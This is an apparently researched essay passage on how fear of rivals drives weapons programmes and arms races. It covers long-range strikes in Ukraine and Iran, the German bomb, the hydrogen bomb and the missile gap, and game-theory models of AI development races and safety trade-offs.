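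The spread of long-range weapons also means more governments could start such a crisis. South Korea, which has no nuclear weapons, has built precision missiles and openly says they are meant to disarm North Korea's nuclear forces. If it fired them, North Korea might retaliate with nuclear weapons and draw in the United States, even if Washington had advised against the strike. The new European missiles could reach targets as far as the Urals. Researchers cited by Liang and Satoh say European officials regard them as tools for fighting a conventional war, not as a step towards nuclear use. Russian planners cannot tell from the missiles themselves whether this is true, so the security dilemma applies here too.

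Cyberattacks could reach command networks without any missile. In principle, an intruder could cut nuclear forces off from their leaders or feed them false information. The United States has acknowledged using cyber operations in its strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 and against Venezuela in January 2026, and India and Pakistan openly combined them with fighting for the first time in May 2025. AI may soon give this capability to more states, because software that finds and exploits flaws can do some of the work of scarce experts. SIPRI calls AI the defining variable in cybersecurity and notes that it also helps defenders. States can use satellites to count a rival's silos and submarines but not the software flaws it has found and kept secret, so leaders will have even less information when they judge this part of the balance.

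### How the same weapons might keep the peace

Trinkunas and Lin also set out the opposite case, although they and their fellow contributors are pessimistic about the near future. A weak state with good missiles and drones may be able to do so much damage that a stronger one leaves it alone. If that worked, fewer states might want nuclear weapons. Leaders would also have more choices in a crisis, because a government that can destroy an airbase with a conventional missile does not have to choose between a nuclear strike and doing nothing.

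New technology may protect nuclear forces as well as threaten them. The surveillance needed to find a mobile launcher depends on sensors and software that the other side can deceive. During the 2019 Hong Kong protests, demonstrators dazzled cameras with hand-held lasers and used masks and umbrellas to defeat facial recognition. An army could use similar methods on a larger scale to hide missiles. It would only need to create enough doubt about their location to make a first strike seem too risky.

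However, extra choices can also make limited wars easier to start. This is another example of the stability-instability paradox, in which states that do not expect a nuclear war feel freer to fight smaller ones.

Suppose a state would gain 5 units from a limited attack and lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. If the attack has a 1 percent chance of leading to nuclear war, the expected loss is 10, and the state holds back. If safer nuclear forces and more conventional options reduce that chance to 0.1 percent, the expected loss falls to 1, and the state attacks. Twenty such attacks carry a combined risk of nuclear war of about 2 percent, compared with no risk from attacks when the state held back. Real leaders do not calculate like this, but the example shows how making each clash safer could increase the total danger if it led to enough clashes.

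### Ukraine's strikes inside Russia

Trinkunas and Lin suggest that the war in Ukraine may be an example of the paradox between great powers. Russia invaded Ukraine and Western states sent Ukraine arms, with each side protected by its own nuclear weapons. Both sides seriously harmed each other while avoiding a direct war.

Ukraine's long-range campaign has since grown much larger. Using data from the conflict monitor ACLED, the news agency AFP counted nearly 500 strikes on targets more than 500 kilometres away between January and 20 November 2026, according to Arab News' *Ukrainian long-range strikes spreading across globe*. That is more than in the first four years of the war combined. Russia's defence ministry reported intercepting more than 43,000 drones over the summer, up from 7,700 a year earlier.

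Oil has been a main target. Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026), a Ukrainian tally, estimates that the month's attacks affected about 60 percent of Russia's refining capacity. The loss of output is smaller, since a refinery can keep working after being hit. UA.News' *Retaliatory Strikes* cites the International Energy Agency's finding that Russian refining in June was about 30 percent lower than a year earlier, and at its lowest in more than 20 years.

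Russia's nuclear weapons did not deter any of this, but they did influence the United States. Vladimir Putin put Russian nuclear forces on a special alert early in the invasion, and in the autumn of 2022 the Biden administration seriously worried that Russia would use a nuclear weapon on the battlefield. According to Trinkunas and Lin, such threats slowed American supplies of advanced weapons, and Ukraine responded by putting more effort into developing its own cruise missiles and heavy drones.

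The fighting has also spread beyond Ukraine and Russia. Fakti's *Ukraine has expanded its long-range strikes deep inside Russia* reports that Ukrainian naval drones attacked a Russian warship in the Libyan port of Benghazi in November 2026, and that two wounded Libyan servicemen later died. Russia has answered with mass attacks on Ukrainian cities and power supplies, but neither the loss of bombers nor the damage to its refineries has led it to use nuclear weapons.

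This is reassuring, because before the war many people would have expected a nuclear power to tolerate far less. But Ukraine cannot disarm Russia or conquer it, and its campaign grew over several years, which gave each government time to learn what the other would accept. A sudden NATO attack on the same targets could look like the start of something much larger. No one outside the Kremlin knows how close Russia came to using a nuclear weapon in 2022.

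Ukraine is also a poor test of whether conventional weapons prevent war, because it acquired most of its long-range arsenal after the invasion. It is uncertain whether these weapons even help end a war. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Ukraine's presidential office, has said that long-range strikes alone cannot win the war. Elbridge Colby, the American deputy secretary of defence, said that strikes meant to hurt the Russian population had not stopped Russia's offensive.

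### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran is a better test of conventional deterrence because it had a large missile force before the war began. Israel still launched a preventive attack on Iran's nuclear programme on 13 June 2025, from about 2,000 kilometres away. The United States joined the attack on 22 June, bombing three nuclear sites, and the fighting ended two days later.

Strategic Simplicity's *Conventional Long-range Strike, Defense, and Strategic Effects* attributes the quick end of the war between Israel and Iran to a combination of attack and defence. Iran fired more than 500 missiles and large numbers of drones, but they killed only 28 Israelis and did no substantial damage to military sites or critical infrastructure. Iran was suffering badly and could not do comparable harm to Israel, so it stopped. But the defence used up interceptors quickly. The United States reportedly used more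 than 200 in 12 days, and Israel probably used more than 100. In a long war between nuclear powers, a side that was losing and had run out of interceptors or conventional missiles might turn to nuclear weapons.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. President Trump expected victory within four to six weeks, according to Steven Cook in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Iran War at Six Months*. Iran instead widened the war. Long War Journal's *Iran's war against regional states* (2026) lists attacks by Iran and allied militias on nine states, including 2,256 drones and 563 missiles aimed at the United Arab Emirates. The attacks hit airports, oil refineries and desalination plants as well as American bases. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil passes.

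A ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June halted most of the fighting but did not settle the conflict. *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) said in July that Iran was dictating the terms of the peace. By December, neither side was setting the terms. CBS News' *Live Updates* for 4 December describes a strait that Iran still refused to reopen, an American blockade of Iranian ports, and talk of new Israeli strikes.

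The two wars involved much the same weapons, and missile defence was important in both. Strategic Simplicity says the main difference was what was at stake. In 2025 Iran's leaders could stop fighting and remain in power, but in 2026 their enemies were trying to remove them. Iran had also had eight months to prepare, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from the stakes and how much from experience. Either way, knowing each side's weapons would not have been enough to predict how long the second war would last.

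After its leaders were killed, Iran adapted by letting lower ranks choose targets and decide when to fire, The National reports. This was a sensible way for a conventional force to survive, but in a nuclear force it would be the kind of advance delegation that worries Trinkunas and Lin. That danger did not arise in either war, because Iran had no nuclear weapons and could not threaten the American or Israeli arsenals, so no government had to decide whether to use its nuclear weapons before it lost them. Among the recent exchanges of long-range strikes, only the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan had nuclear-armed states on both sides.

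The Iranian case does show how unreliable conventional deterrence can be. In Waltz's view, nuclear deterrence does not require a close estimate of the damage. But the damage from conventional missiles depends on how many there are, how accurate they are and how many the defence will stop, and leaders can easily misjudge this. The small number of Israeli deaths in June 2025 may have suggested that a second attack would bring little harm. It brought serious harm, but Iran's ability to inflict that harm had not prevented the attack. The likely damage also changes whenever one side improves its missiles or defences, which gives both sides a reason to make such improvements quickly.

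The spread of long-range non-nuclear weapons may encourage nuclear proliferation, the opposite of what Trinkunas and Lin hope. Cook thinks that Iran's incentive to build a bomb is now greater than ever, and SIPRI observes that the June 2025 war showed how vulnerable states without nuclear weapons are to those that have them. That war also ended the International Atomic Energy Agency's continuous monitoring of Iran's nuclear facilities. CBS News reported that in November 2026 an Iranian deputy foreign minister ruled out inspections of the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended. The attackers therefore know less about Iran's nuclear programme and have more reason to fear it.

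## How did fear of a rival drive earlier weapons programmes?

Israel and the United States now have to guess how far Iran's nuclear work has got. American leaders had to make the same guess about Germany in the 1940s and later about the Soviet Union, and more than once they responded by speeding up their own weapons programmes. Historians can compare what those leaders believed with what the rival was doing. The war in Ukraine allows a similar comparison for some recent weapons.

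### The German bomb

The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. Allied scientists, many of them refugees from Nazism, feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first, and they had good reasons. HistoryNet notes that the Germans began research on uranium two years before the Americans. The Germans also quickly rebuilt a damaged Norwegian plant that made heavy water, an ingredient for one type of reactor. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American ones would be ready. Compton had no intelligence about the German work, but he assumed that German scientists knew what he knew and might have started sooner.

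The Germans knew much the same as the Americans but drew the opposite conclusion. In mid-1942, just as the Americans moved from research to production, the Germans decided that a bomb would take an immense effort, more than they could spare, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. They continued with a modest reactor project. Historians still argue about its purpose (Kant, 2002, *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*), but the project never approached the scale needed to produce a weapon.

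By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that Germany's work on an atomic bomb was making no real progress. Agents could easily follow the movements of its leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, and saw no sign of the huge factories a bomb would require. In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, who directed the American programme, the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German bomb was unlikely, but he refused to treat the matter as settled while any doubt remained.

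Groves had also set up the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and officers who followed the Allied armies through Europe looking for evidence of a German bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, two Italian physicists told the team that Germany would need at least ten years to build one. In November 1944, papers found at the University of Strasbourg helped persuade the mission's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Groves seems to have had doubts until the following spring, when the Allies held the German scientists and their equipment.

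The discovery did not slow the Manhattan Project. Makhijani, who examined its declassified records, found that its leaders had been considering other targets for some time. On 5 May 1943 the committee in charge favoured dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific, reasoning that the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. The discussion was early and speculative, but the project's scientists, who thought they were racing Germany, knew nothing about it.

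Officials also had a political reason to finish. The project had first claim on scarce wartime materials, and members of Congress, including Senator Harry Truman, wanted to know what it was doing with them. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran war mobilisation, warned President Roosevelt that if the project failed, it would face relentless investigation. The United States was also still fighting Japan, and the bomb could help end that war even though the project had begun because of Germany.

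One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, a Pole in the British team at Los Alamos, left after learning that the Germans had given up their bomb project. He sailed home on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, from an essay he published in 1985, he says the most common reason colleagues gave for staying was curiosity about whether their calculations would prove right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared that leaving would hurt their careers. He thought most were happy to let others decide how to use their work.

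This account rests only on Rotblat's memory after forty years, and Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, warns that the usual story of his departure is too simple. Rotblat had reasoned like Groves for most of 1944. In a passage quoted by Underwood (2009), in *Joseph Rotblat*, he explains that he carried on, unhappily, because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a short cut.

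The Germans misjudged their rivals too. *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) describes ten captured physicists who believed they were far ahead of the Allies until they heard that Hiroshima had been bombed. According to *Time*, Goudsmit told the Senate that leading German physicists had thought atomic bombs were a hundred years away. The Germans saw no race and felt no need to hurry, unlike the Americans, who hurried because they imagined one.

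### The hydrogen bomb

American intelligence then underestimated the Soviet nuclear programme. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. Several American scientists and officials, including the physicist Edward Teller, wanted to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, or "super". This weapon would use an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion and could be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

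The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, for advice on developing the hydrogen bomb. At the end of October 1949, all eight members present opposed the idea, although they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Six of them signed a statement that nobody should ever build it. At the 1954 hearing that cost him his security clearance, Oppenheimer conceded that the statement opposed the whole programme and not only a crash effort, according to the testimony printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to renounce the weapon. In the hearing transcript edited by Polenberg (2002), *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Fermi said he wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born".

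The six argued that even if the Soviet Union went ahead and built the super, the United States could deter an attack without owning the same weapon, because it could retaliate with comparable effect using its large stock of atomic bombs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed. They held that the country would be in an intolerable position if an enemy had the hydrogen bomb and it did not, partly because of how other governments would see the balance of power.

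On 31 January 1950 President Truman met his advisers for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, heard that they could, and decided to go ahead with an American one. His question did not address the committee's main point, that a Soviet bomb might not weaken the United States' ability to retaliate. Within days Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had confessed to spying for the Soviet Union, and in March he approved a larger effort aimed at production.

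The fear was well founded this time. Soviet physicists had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1948, and their government ordered its development in February 1950. The United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller and less advanced one in August 1953 and a weapon of the modern type in November 1955.

Participants on both sides have since disagreed about whether Truman could have waited to develop the hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet one, thought Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and continued his own programme. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued that the United States could safely have held back until it detected a Soviet test and then caught up. Both may be right. The Soviet programme might have continued despite American restraint,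 but the United States had so many atomic bombs that it might still have been secure.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. American analysts knew that the Soviets could build such missiles but not how many they were building. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so the analysts forecast how many missiles Soviet industry could produce. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the highest guesses by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The declassified National Intelligence Estimates, which the CIA prepared with the armed services and other agencies, show how these forecasts changed.

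| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 100 possible in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 already in place, in the CIA director's view |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 already in place |
| Later evidence for 1961 | About 4 |

The first successful American spy satellite mission, in August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together, and by September 1961 analysts had looked at most of the places where missiles were likely to be. The analysts had been right about what Soviet industry could do, but the first Soviet intercontinental missile was huge and slow to prepare for launch, so Moscow had chosen to build very few and wait for a better one.

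John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. In his first months as president he ordered ten more submarines armed with Polaris missiles and doubled the capacity to produce silo-based Minuteman missiles. In October 1961 his government publicly acknowledged that the gap did not exist. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, announced that the United States could do at least as much damage after absorbing a Soviet first strike as the Soviet Union could do by launching one. But the build-up continued, and by 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles on land and 656 missiles on submarines.

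That year Robert McNamara, who had been defence secretary throughout the build-up, admitted that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known what the Soviet Union was planning. Satellite photographs had shown how many missiles the Soviet Union had in 1961, before most of the American missiles were built, but defence planners were worried about how many it might have in 1965. McNamara also faced Air Force leaders who wanted two or three times as many Minuteman missiles, so the photographs may have helped him limit the build-up even though they did not reverse it.

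Some of the new missiles would have made sense even without a missile gap. Missiles in silos and submarines were much harder to destroy than bombers on open airfields, so they strengthened American second-strike capability. The size of the force is harder to defend. It left the Soviet Union far behind, as Gilpatric had now said publicly. A year later Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, and by the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had more than 1,500 intercontinental missiles of its own. It might have built many of these anyway, but the American lead gave it a strong reason to build them.

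### Hypersonic missiles and glide bombs in Ukraine

*Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use* (Tracy, 2026) compares what experts and officials expected of four Russian weapons with how the weapons performed in Ukraine. Two of them, the Kinzhal and the Tsirkon, are usually called hypersonic missiles, which fly through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound.

| Weapon | Expectation or first reaction | Performance |
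|---|---|---|
| Kinzhal, a missile launched from aircraft | Impossible to intercept | By late 2024 Ukraine was stopping about a quarter of those it tried to intercept |
| Tsirkon, a cruise missile | Harder to stop than the Kinzhal | Ukraine reportedly intercepted just over a third by the end of 2024 |
| Oreshnik, a ballistic missile with a range of thousands of kilometres | Few people expected it; early reports called it hypersonic or intercontinental | Limited damage in its first strike, in November 2024 |
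| UMPK, a kit that turns old bombs into guided glide bombs | Primitive, and a sign that Russia was running out of missiles | Very hard to stop, and a major cause of recent Russian advances |

In 2020 General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, told senators that there was no defence against hypersonic weapons. Ukraine first shot down a Kinzhal in May 2023, using an American Patriot system and a type of interceptor designed in the 1990s. The head of the US Missile Defense Agency then told Congress that such a defence was feasible. Some alarm persisted, as many commentators decided that the Kinzhal was not truly hypersonic and moved their expectations to the Tsirkon, until Ukraine reported intercepting that too. Tracy calls the general pattern normalisation through use. Once people see a weapon in battle, they start to treat it as ordinary, whether they had overestimated or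 underestimated it.

The interception figures show that Milley was wrong, but most of the missiles still got through. If each Kinzhal has a 25 percent chance of being stopped, a salvo of four has a 99.6 percent chance of landing at least one. One missile with a nuclear warhead would be enough to destroy a city. But older ballistic missiles could do the same, so the hypersonic ones added less to the nuclear threat than the alarm suggested. The first Oreshnik strike was a poor test of that missile's power, because its warheads reportedly carried no explosives.

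Tracy studied what people said about these weapons, which can change even if their purchases don't. American officials played down Russia's hypersonic missiles from 2022, yet in August 2025 the US Army was still promoting its own version as a "game-changing capability". Tracy also leaves out small drones because their explosives are much less powerful, but many people think drones have changed the war in Ukraine more than any missile has. CEPA's *Precision Weapons Revolutionize Russia's War in Ukraine* attributes a real revolution to the combination of constant surveillance, cheap autonomous weapons and great accuracy. If that is right, a study of one weapon at a time could miss it.

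### Why officials expect too much of new weapons

The US Army quotation comes from Lin's *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026), which tries to explain why American officials so often promise more than a weapon delivers. The US Navy, for example, spent about $500 million over 15 years on an electromagnetic gun that its supporters called revolutionary. The Navy cancelled it in 2021 because the barrels wore out quickly and ships could not supply enough power.

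Some of Lin's explanations are psychological. Busy people seize on early results, which are usually good, since a programme with bad early results would not have started. They plan for the best case and ignore how late and expensive similar projects turned out to be. They also believe welcome claims if the evidence allows it, but believe unwelcome ones only if the evidence forces them to. Groves's treatment of the German evidence looks similar, since he accepted the danger on slight evidence but demanded near certainty before dismissing it. But a German bomb would have been so disastrous that some asymmetry was reasonable.

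Culture adds to this. American soldiers learn never to give up on a mission, and managers who bring that attitude to engineering can mistake a warning for defeatism. In the early 2000s the US Army spent at least $19 billion on the Future Combat System, a network of vehicles, drones and sensors, before cancelling it. A later review found that managers had felt they should stay positive and not dwell on problems. Americans also remember radar and the atomic bomb as the inventions that won the Second World War, which makes it easier to believe that the next one will be decisive.

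The organisational causes are the most relevant to arms races. A programme manager who admits to serious problems may lose the budget to a rival programme, so reports tend to be hopeful. Lin points out that outsiders can't tell whether the manager is misleading them or sincerely believes the reports. In *Beyond the Hype*, an interview in Texas National Security Review, Tracy observes that officials can also win money from Congress by warning that a foreign adversary is about to leap ahead.

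The estimates of June 1961 fit this account. The US Air Force, which operated the land-based missiles, thought the Soviet Union already had at least 120 launchers. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, thought there were only a few. The Army and Navy were right, but a low estimate also served their interests, so they may have been right partly by luck.

Optimism about its own weapons makes a country think it can win an arms race, and fear of a rival's weapons makes it think it must take part. Both often rest on what York called the fallacy of the last move, the belief that one new weapon will give a permanent advantage because the other side will not find an answer. Lin's main example is the American decision to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile in the early 1970s. In 1971 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, called this the last frontier of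 American advantage in strategic nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union soon did the same, and its larger missiles could carry more warheads. Once both sides had multiple warheads on their missiles, each had a new reason to strike first.

### When the threat was real

Underestimating a rival has also done harm, so these examples don't mean that leaders should discount every alarm. Ukraine's soldiers have suffered heavily from glide bombs that analysts dismissed as primitive. American forecasters were wrong about the Soviet atomic bomb in 1949 and greatly overestimated the number of Soviet missiles around 1960. They then overcorrected, and for much of the 1960s they expected fewer missiles than the Soviet Union went on to build.

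In the interview, Tracy also describes American engineers who designed decoys in the early 1960s to get missile warheads past Soviet defences, which they assumed would resemble American ones. At a parade in 1964, the Soviet military displayed Galosh, an interceptor for a very different system that was meant to destroy warheads above the atmosphere with large nuclear explosions. The decoys were too small for Soviet radars to notice and so close together that one explosion could have destroyed them all. Building the same decoys faster would not have helped, because the engineers needed better information about the defences they faced.

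Pessimism about a technology can also be a mistake. Lin recalls that in 1977 government auditors criticised the satellite navigation system now called GPS because its military users had not formally established that they needed it. Almost every American ship, aircraft and missile now relies on GPS. Lin thinks people tend to expect too much of a new technology in its first years and too little later.

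Fear has sometimes led to programmes that worked against a real threat. In the 1930s the British government feared German bombers and hurried to build a chain of radar stations. The bombers came in 1940, and radar helped the Royal Air Force defeat them. Stalin made the Soviet atomic bomb an urgent priority after Hiroshima, and he was right that the United States had a weapon he lacked. Germany's "wonder weapons" are a counterexample. The V-2 missile and the Me 262 jet fighter were more advanced than anything the Allies had in service, but Lin argues that they took resources from ordinary arms that would have helped Germany more.

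The decision to build the atomic bomb was reasonable, even though the fear behind the Manhattan Project proved false. If a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been a thousand times worse than the cost of the project, even a 1 percent chance of it would have justified spending ten times as much. In 1942 nobody could have put the chance that low. But the same reasoning makes a programme very hard to stop, because no evidence can bring the probability down to zero. It also includes only the danger of letting the rival win. CERN Courier reports that by 1944 many of the project's scientists had begun to fear a nuclear arms race after the war, a danger that finishing the bomb made more likely.

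### How much can four cases prove?

The missile gap is the clearest case of a false alarm, and the hydrogen bomb is the clearest case of a real threat. The German threat looked real in 1942 but not by late 1944, and people underestimated some of the four Russian weapons and overestimated others. Even three false alarms in these four cases would have been weak evidence that leaders usually exaggerate such threats. If leaders exaggerated half of them, four cases picked at random would include at least three exaggerations 31 percent of the time.

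These cases are also a selective sample. Writers return to the German bomb and the missile gap because the fears differed so sharply from the facts. They cite radar less often because that threat turned out to be real. Supporters of faster development are selective too. Those who now call for an AI Manhattan Project usually mention that the original succeeded, but seldom that Germany had dropped out of the race. Nearly all the evidence also concerns American decisions, because American archives are unusually open. A fairer test would list every major weapons programme that a government justified by a rival's progress, including those historians have forgotten, and compare each fear with the evidence available when the decision was made.

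The cases are better evidence about what happens once a programme is under way. The Manhattan Project continued after the Alsos mission found that Germany had no atomic bomb, and the American missile build-up continued after satellite photographs showed fewer Soviet missiles than feared. By then, in both cases, the government had committed money, factories and reputations, and officials had found further reasons to go on. Two cases cannot establish a general rule, but they show that a government cannot count on reassuring intelligence about a rival to end a race that fear of that rival started.

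## Why does a race lead competitors to accept more danger?

Fear of a rival can lead a government to take risks that it would otherwise refuse. In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller calculated that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and destroy all complex life. His calculations were flawed, but according to the preliminary paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), the Manhattan Project's physicists still worried about a catastrophe until the first test in July 1945. They went ahead with it two months after Germany had surrendered. Game theorists have tried to explain such choices, mostly with models of two competitors.

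### From a prisoner's dilemma to a question of trust

In a simple model, two states each choose whether to race to build a dangerous new technology or hold back. Winning adds 10 points to a state's payoff, losing subtracts 10, and a disaster subtracts 90 from both states' payoffs. If both hold back, each gets zero. A state that races alone is sure to win, and if both race, each has an even chance. The winner has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. The table gives one state's expected payoff.

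| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −14 |
| **Race** | 5 | −4.5 |

The state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The rival can reason the same way, so both race and each gets −4.5, although both could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The British memorandum of 1903 described a mild one, in which Britain and Russia would each build a railway and gain nothing.

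Now raise the chance of disaster to 20 percent.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −26 |
| **Race** | −10 | −18 |

Racing alone now gives −10, which is worse than joint restraint, so a state that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too. If it expects the rival to race, it should still race, because −18 is better than −26. Joint restraint and joint racing are both stable, and which one the states reach depends on what each expects the other to do. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

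*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely disaster must be for the race to change from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game. If winning has value W and disaster has value −D, the change comes when the chance of disaster exceeds W/(W + D). In the tables, D is nine times W, so the threshold is 10 percent. If D were 99 times W, the threshold would be 1 percent. The formula does not include how bad it is to lose the race, so fear of losing cannot by itself turn an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

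Fear of losing does make trust harder, though. In the second table, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to do the same. If the losing state lost 40 points instead of 10, that threshold would rise to 67 percent. The two sides may also disagree about the danger, and one optimist is enough to start a race. If one side thinks the chance of disaster is 5 percent and the other thinks it is 20 percent, the first will race whatever its rival does. The second, knowing this, will race as well.

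### How careful will competitors be?

In reality, competitors also choose how many precautions to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice, and later work on AI races often builds on it. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

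A team gets 1 point for its own success, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e for a rival's success, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 no team cares who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners.

If two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 are completely safe, and neither knows how capable either of them is, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, which adds about 0.01 to its expected payoff. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs a 1 percent risk of disaster, which takes away 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams lower their safety.

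Each further cut brings a smaller gain, because victory is worth less to a team that may cause a disaster. At s = 0.5, a team that cut another 0.01 would gain 0.005 and lose 0.005, so both teams stop there. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent, and each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. Neither team is more likely to win than before. With n teams, the safety level at which they stop is μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller.

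The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for other cases:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity (e) always lowers the risk, and so does a greater role for skill (μ). More teams usually raise it, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. For example, at e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

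Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing, even about themselves. When they know everything, the leader can only be as careful as its lead allows. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead sets its safety level at 0.1, because the second team could profitably undercut any higher level. The disaster then happens nine times in ten. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but drastically reduce safety when they discover they are close. In their model, open information is less risky overall than private information, as in the second row of the table.

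In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, some danger remains even without enmity. When μ is 1, neither of two teams cares who wins, and each knows only its own capability, the formula still gives a 33 percent chance of disaster. A team that became more careful could lose to a weaker, more reckless one, so it stays reckless enough to win. Complete safety by both teams would also be stable in this case, but they lack trust, as in the assurance game.

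These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows the values of μ and e for AI. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. If some safety work helped a team build a better product sooner, rivals would do that work anyway.

### When better safety methods are cancelled out

Stafford and colleagues show that a government's attempt to reduce the danger of a race by funding safety research can backfire. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time, and one starts ahead. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version offers a better chance of victory but a higher risk of a disaster that would harm both states.

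In one example, losing the race is 30 percent as bad as a disaster, and the weaker version of the technology has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. If the powerful version's risk is above about 20 percent, both states can be content to avoid it. The leader waits, and if the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version. If the risk is below about 17 percent, both always deploy the most powerful version they have.

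So research that lowered the risk of the powerful version from 21 to 16 percent would make the race more dangerous, because states that had drawn level would switch to it from a version with a 5 percent risk. Economists call this risk compensation. Further safety improvements would then reduce the danger, because the states would already be using the powerful version.

The problem is worst when rivals are not very hostile. Bitter enemies may deploy the most dangerous version anyway, so making it safer reduces the danger. The paper suggests that researchers might sometimes hold back small safety improvements until they add up to a large one, or work on making a less powerful version safer. Its example is fully autonomous weapons, which major powers had so far avoided for fear of terrible mistakes, but which partial progress could persuade them were safe enough to use.

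The example shows why a technical advance in safety need not make a race safer. It is a warning about some safety research, not a general argument against it. The jump in risk depends on particular numbers, and a state would have to know the risk fairly precisely to switch at 17 percent.

In the same model, a close race is not always the most dangerous, contrary to common belief. A state that is far behind may give up, but one that is slightly behind and very hostile may gamble. In another example, a laggard that deploys its best technology has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. If it caught up, it could deploy something equally effective with a 1 percent chance. Helping it catch up would make everyone safer if it was hostile enough to gamble and its existing technology was good enough to make the gamble worthwhile. Otherwise, the laggard waits, and closing the gap makes the race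 more dangerous. Greater enmity never lowers the risk in this model either.

### Does a bigger disaster deter anyone?

In the first two tables, a high enough chance of disaster gave states a reason to hold back. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first circulated in December 2025, that it may not. The paper is about a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. Let V be the value of AGI to the winner, π the chance that it is safe, D the cost of a disaster to each side and I the cost of building it. If the winner takes everything:

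leader's payoff = πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a state compares leading with following. The difference is πV − I, however large D is. If V is 100, π is 80 percent, D is 1,000 and I is 8, the leader expects −128 and the follower −200, so leading is better by 72. If D rises to 10,000, the leader expects −1,928 and the follower −2,000, and leading is still better by 72.

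Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range in which a state deploys AGI despite expecting a net loss. With D at 1,000, the region covers every value of V from 10 to 260. A larger D does not change what any state does, but it widens the region because more of the same decisions become harmful.

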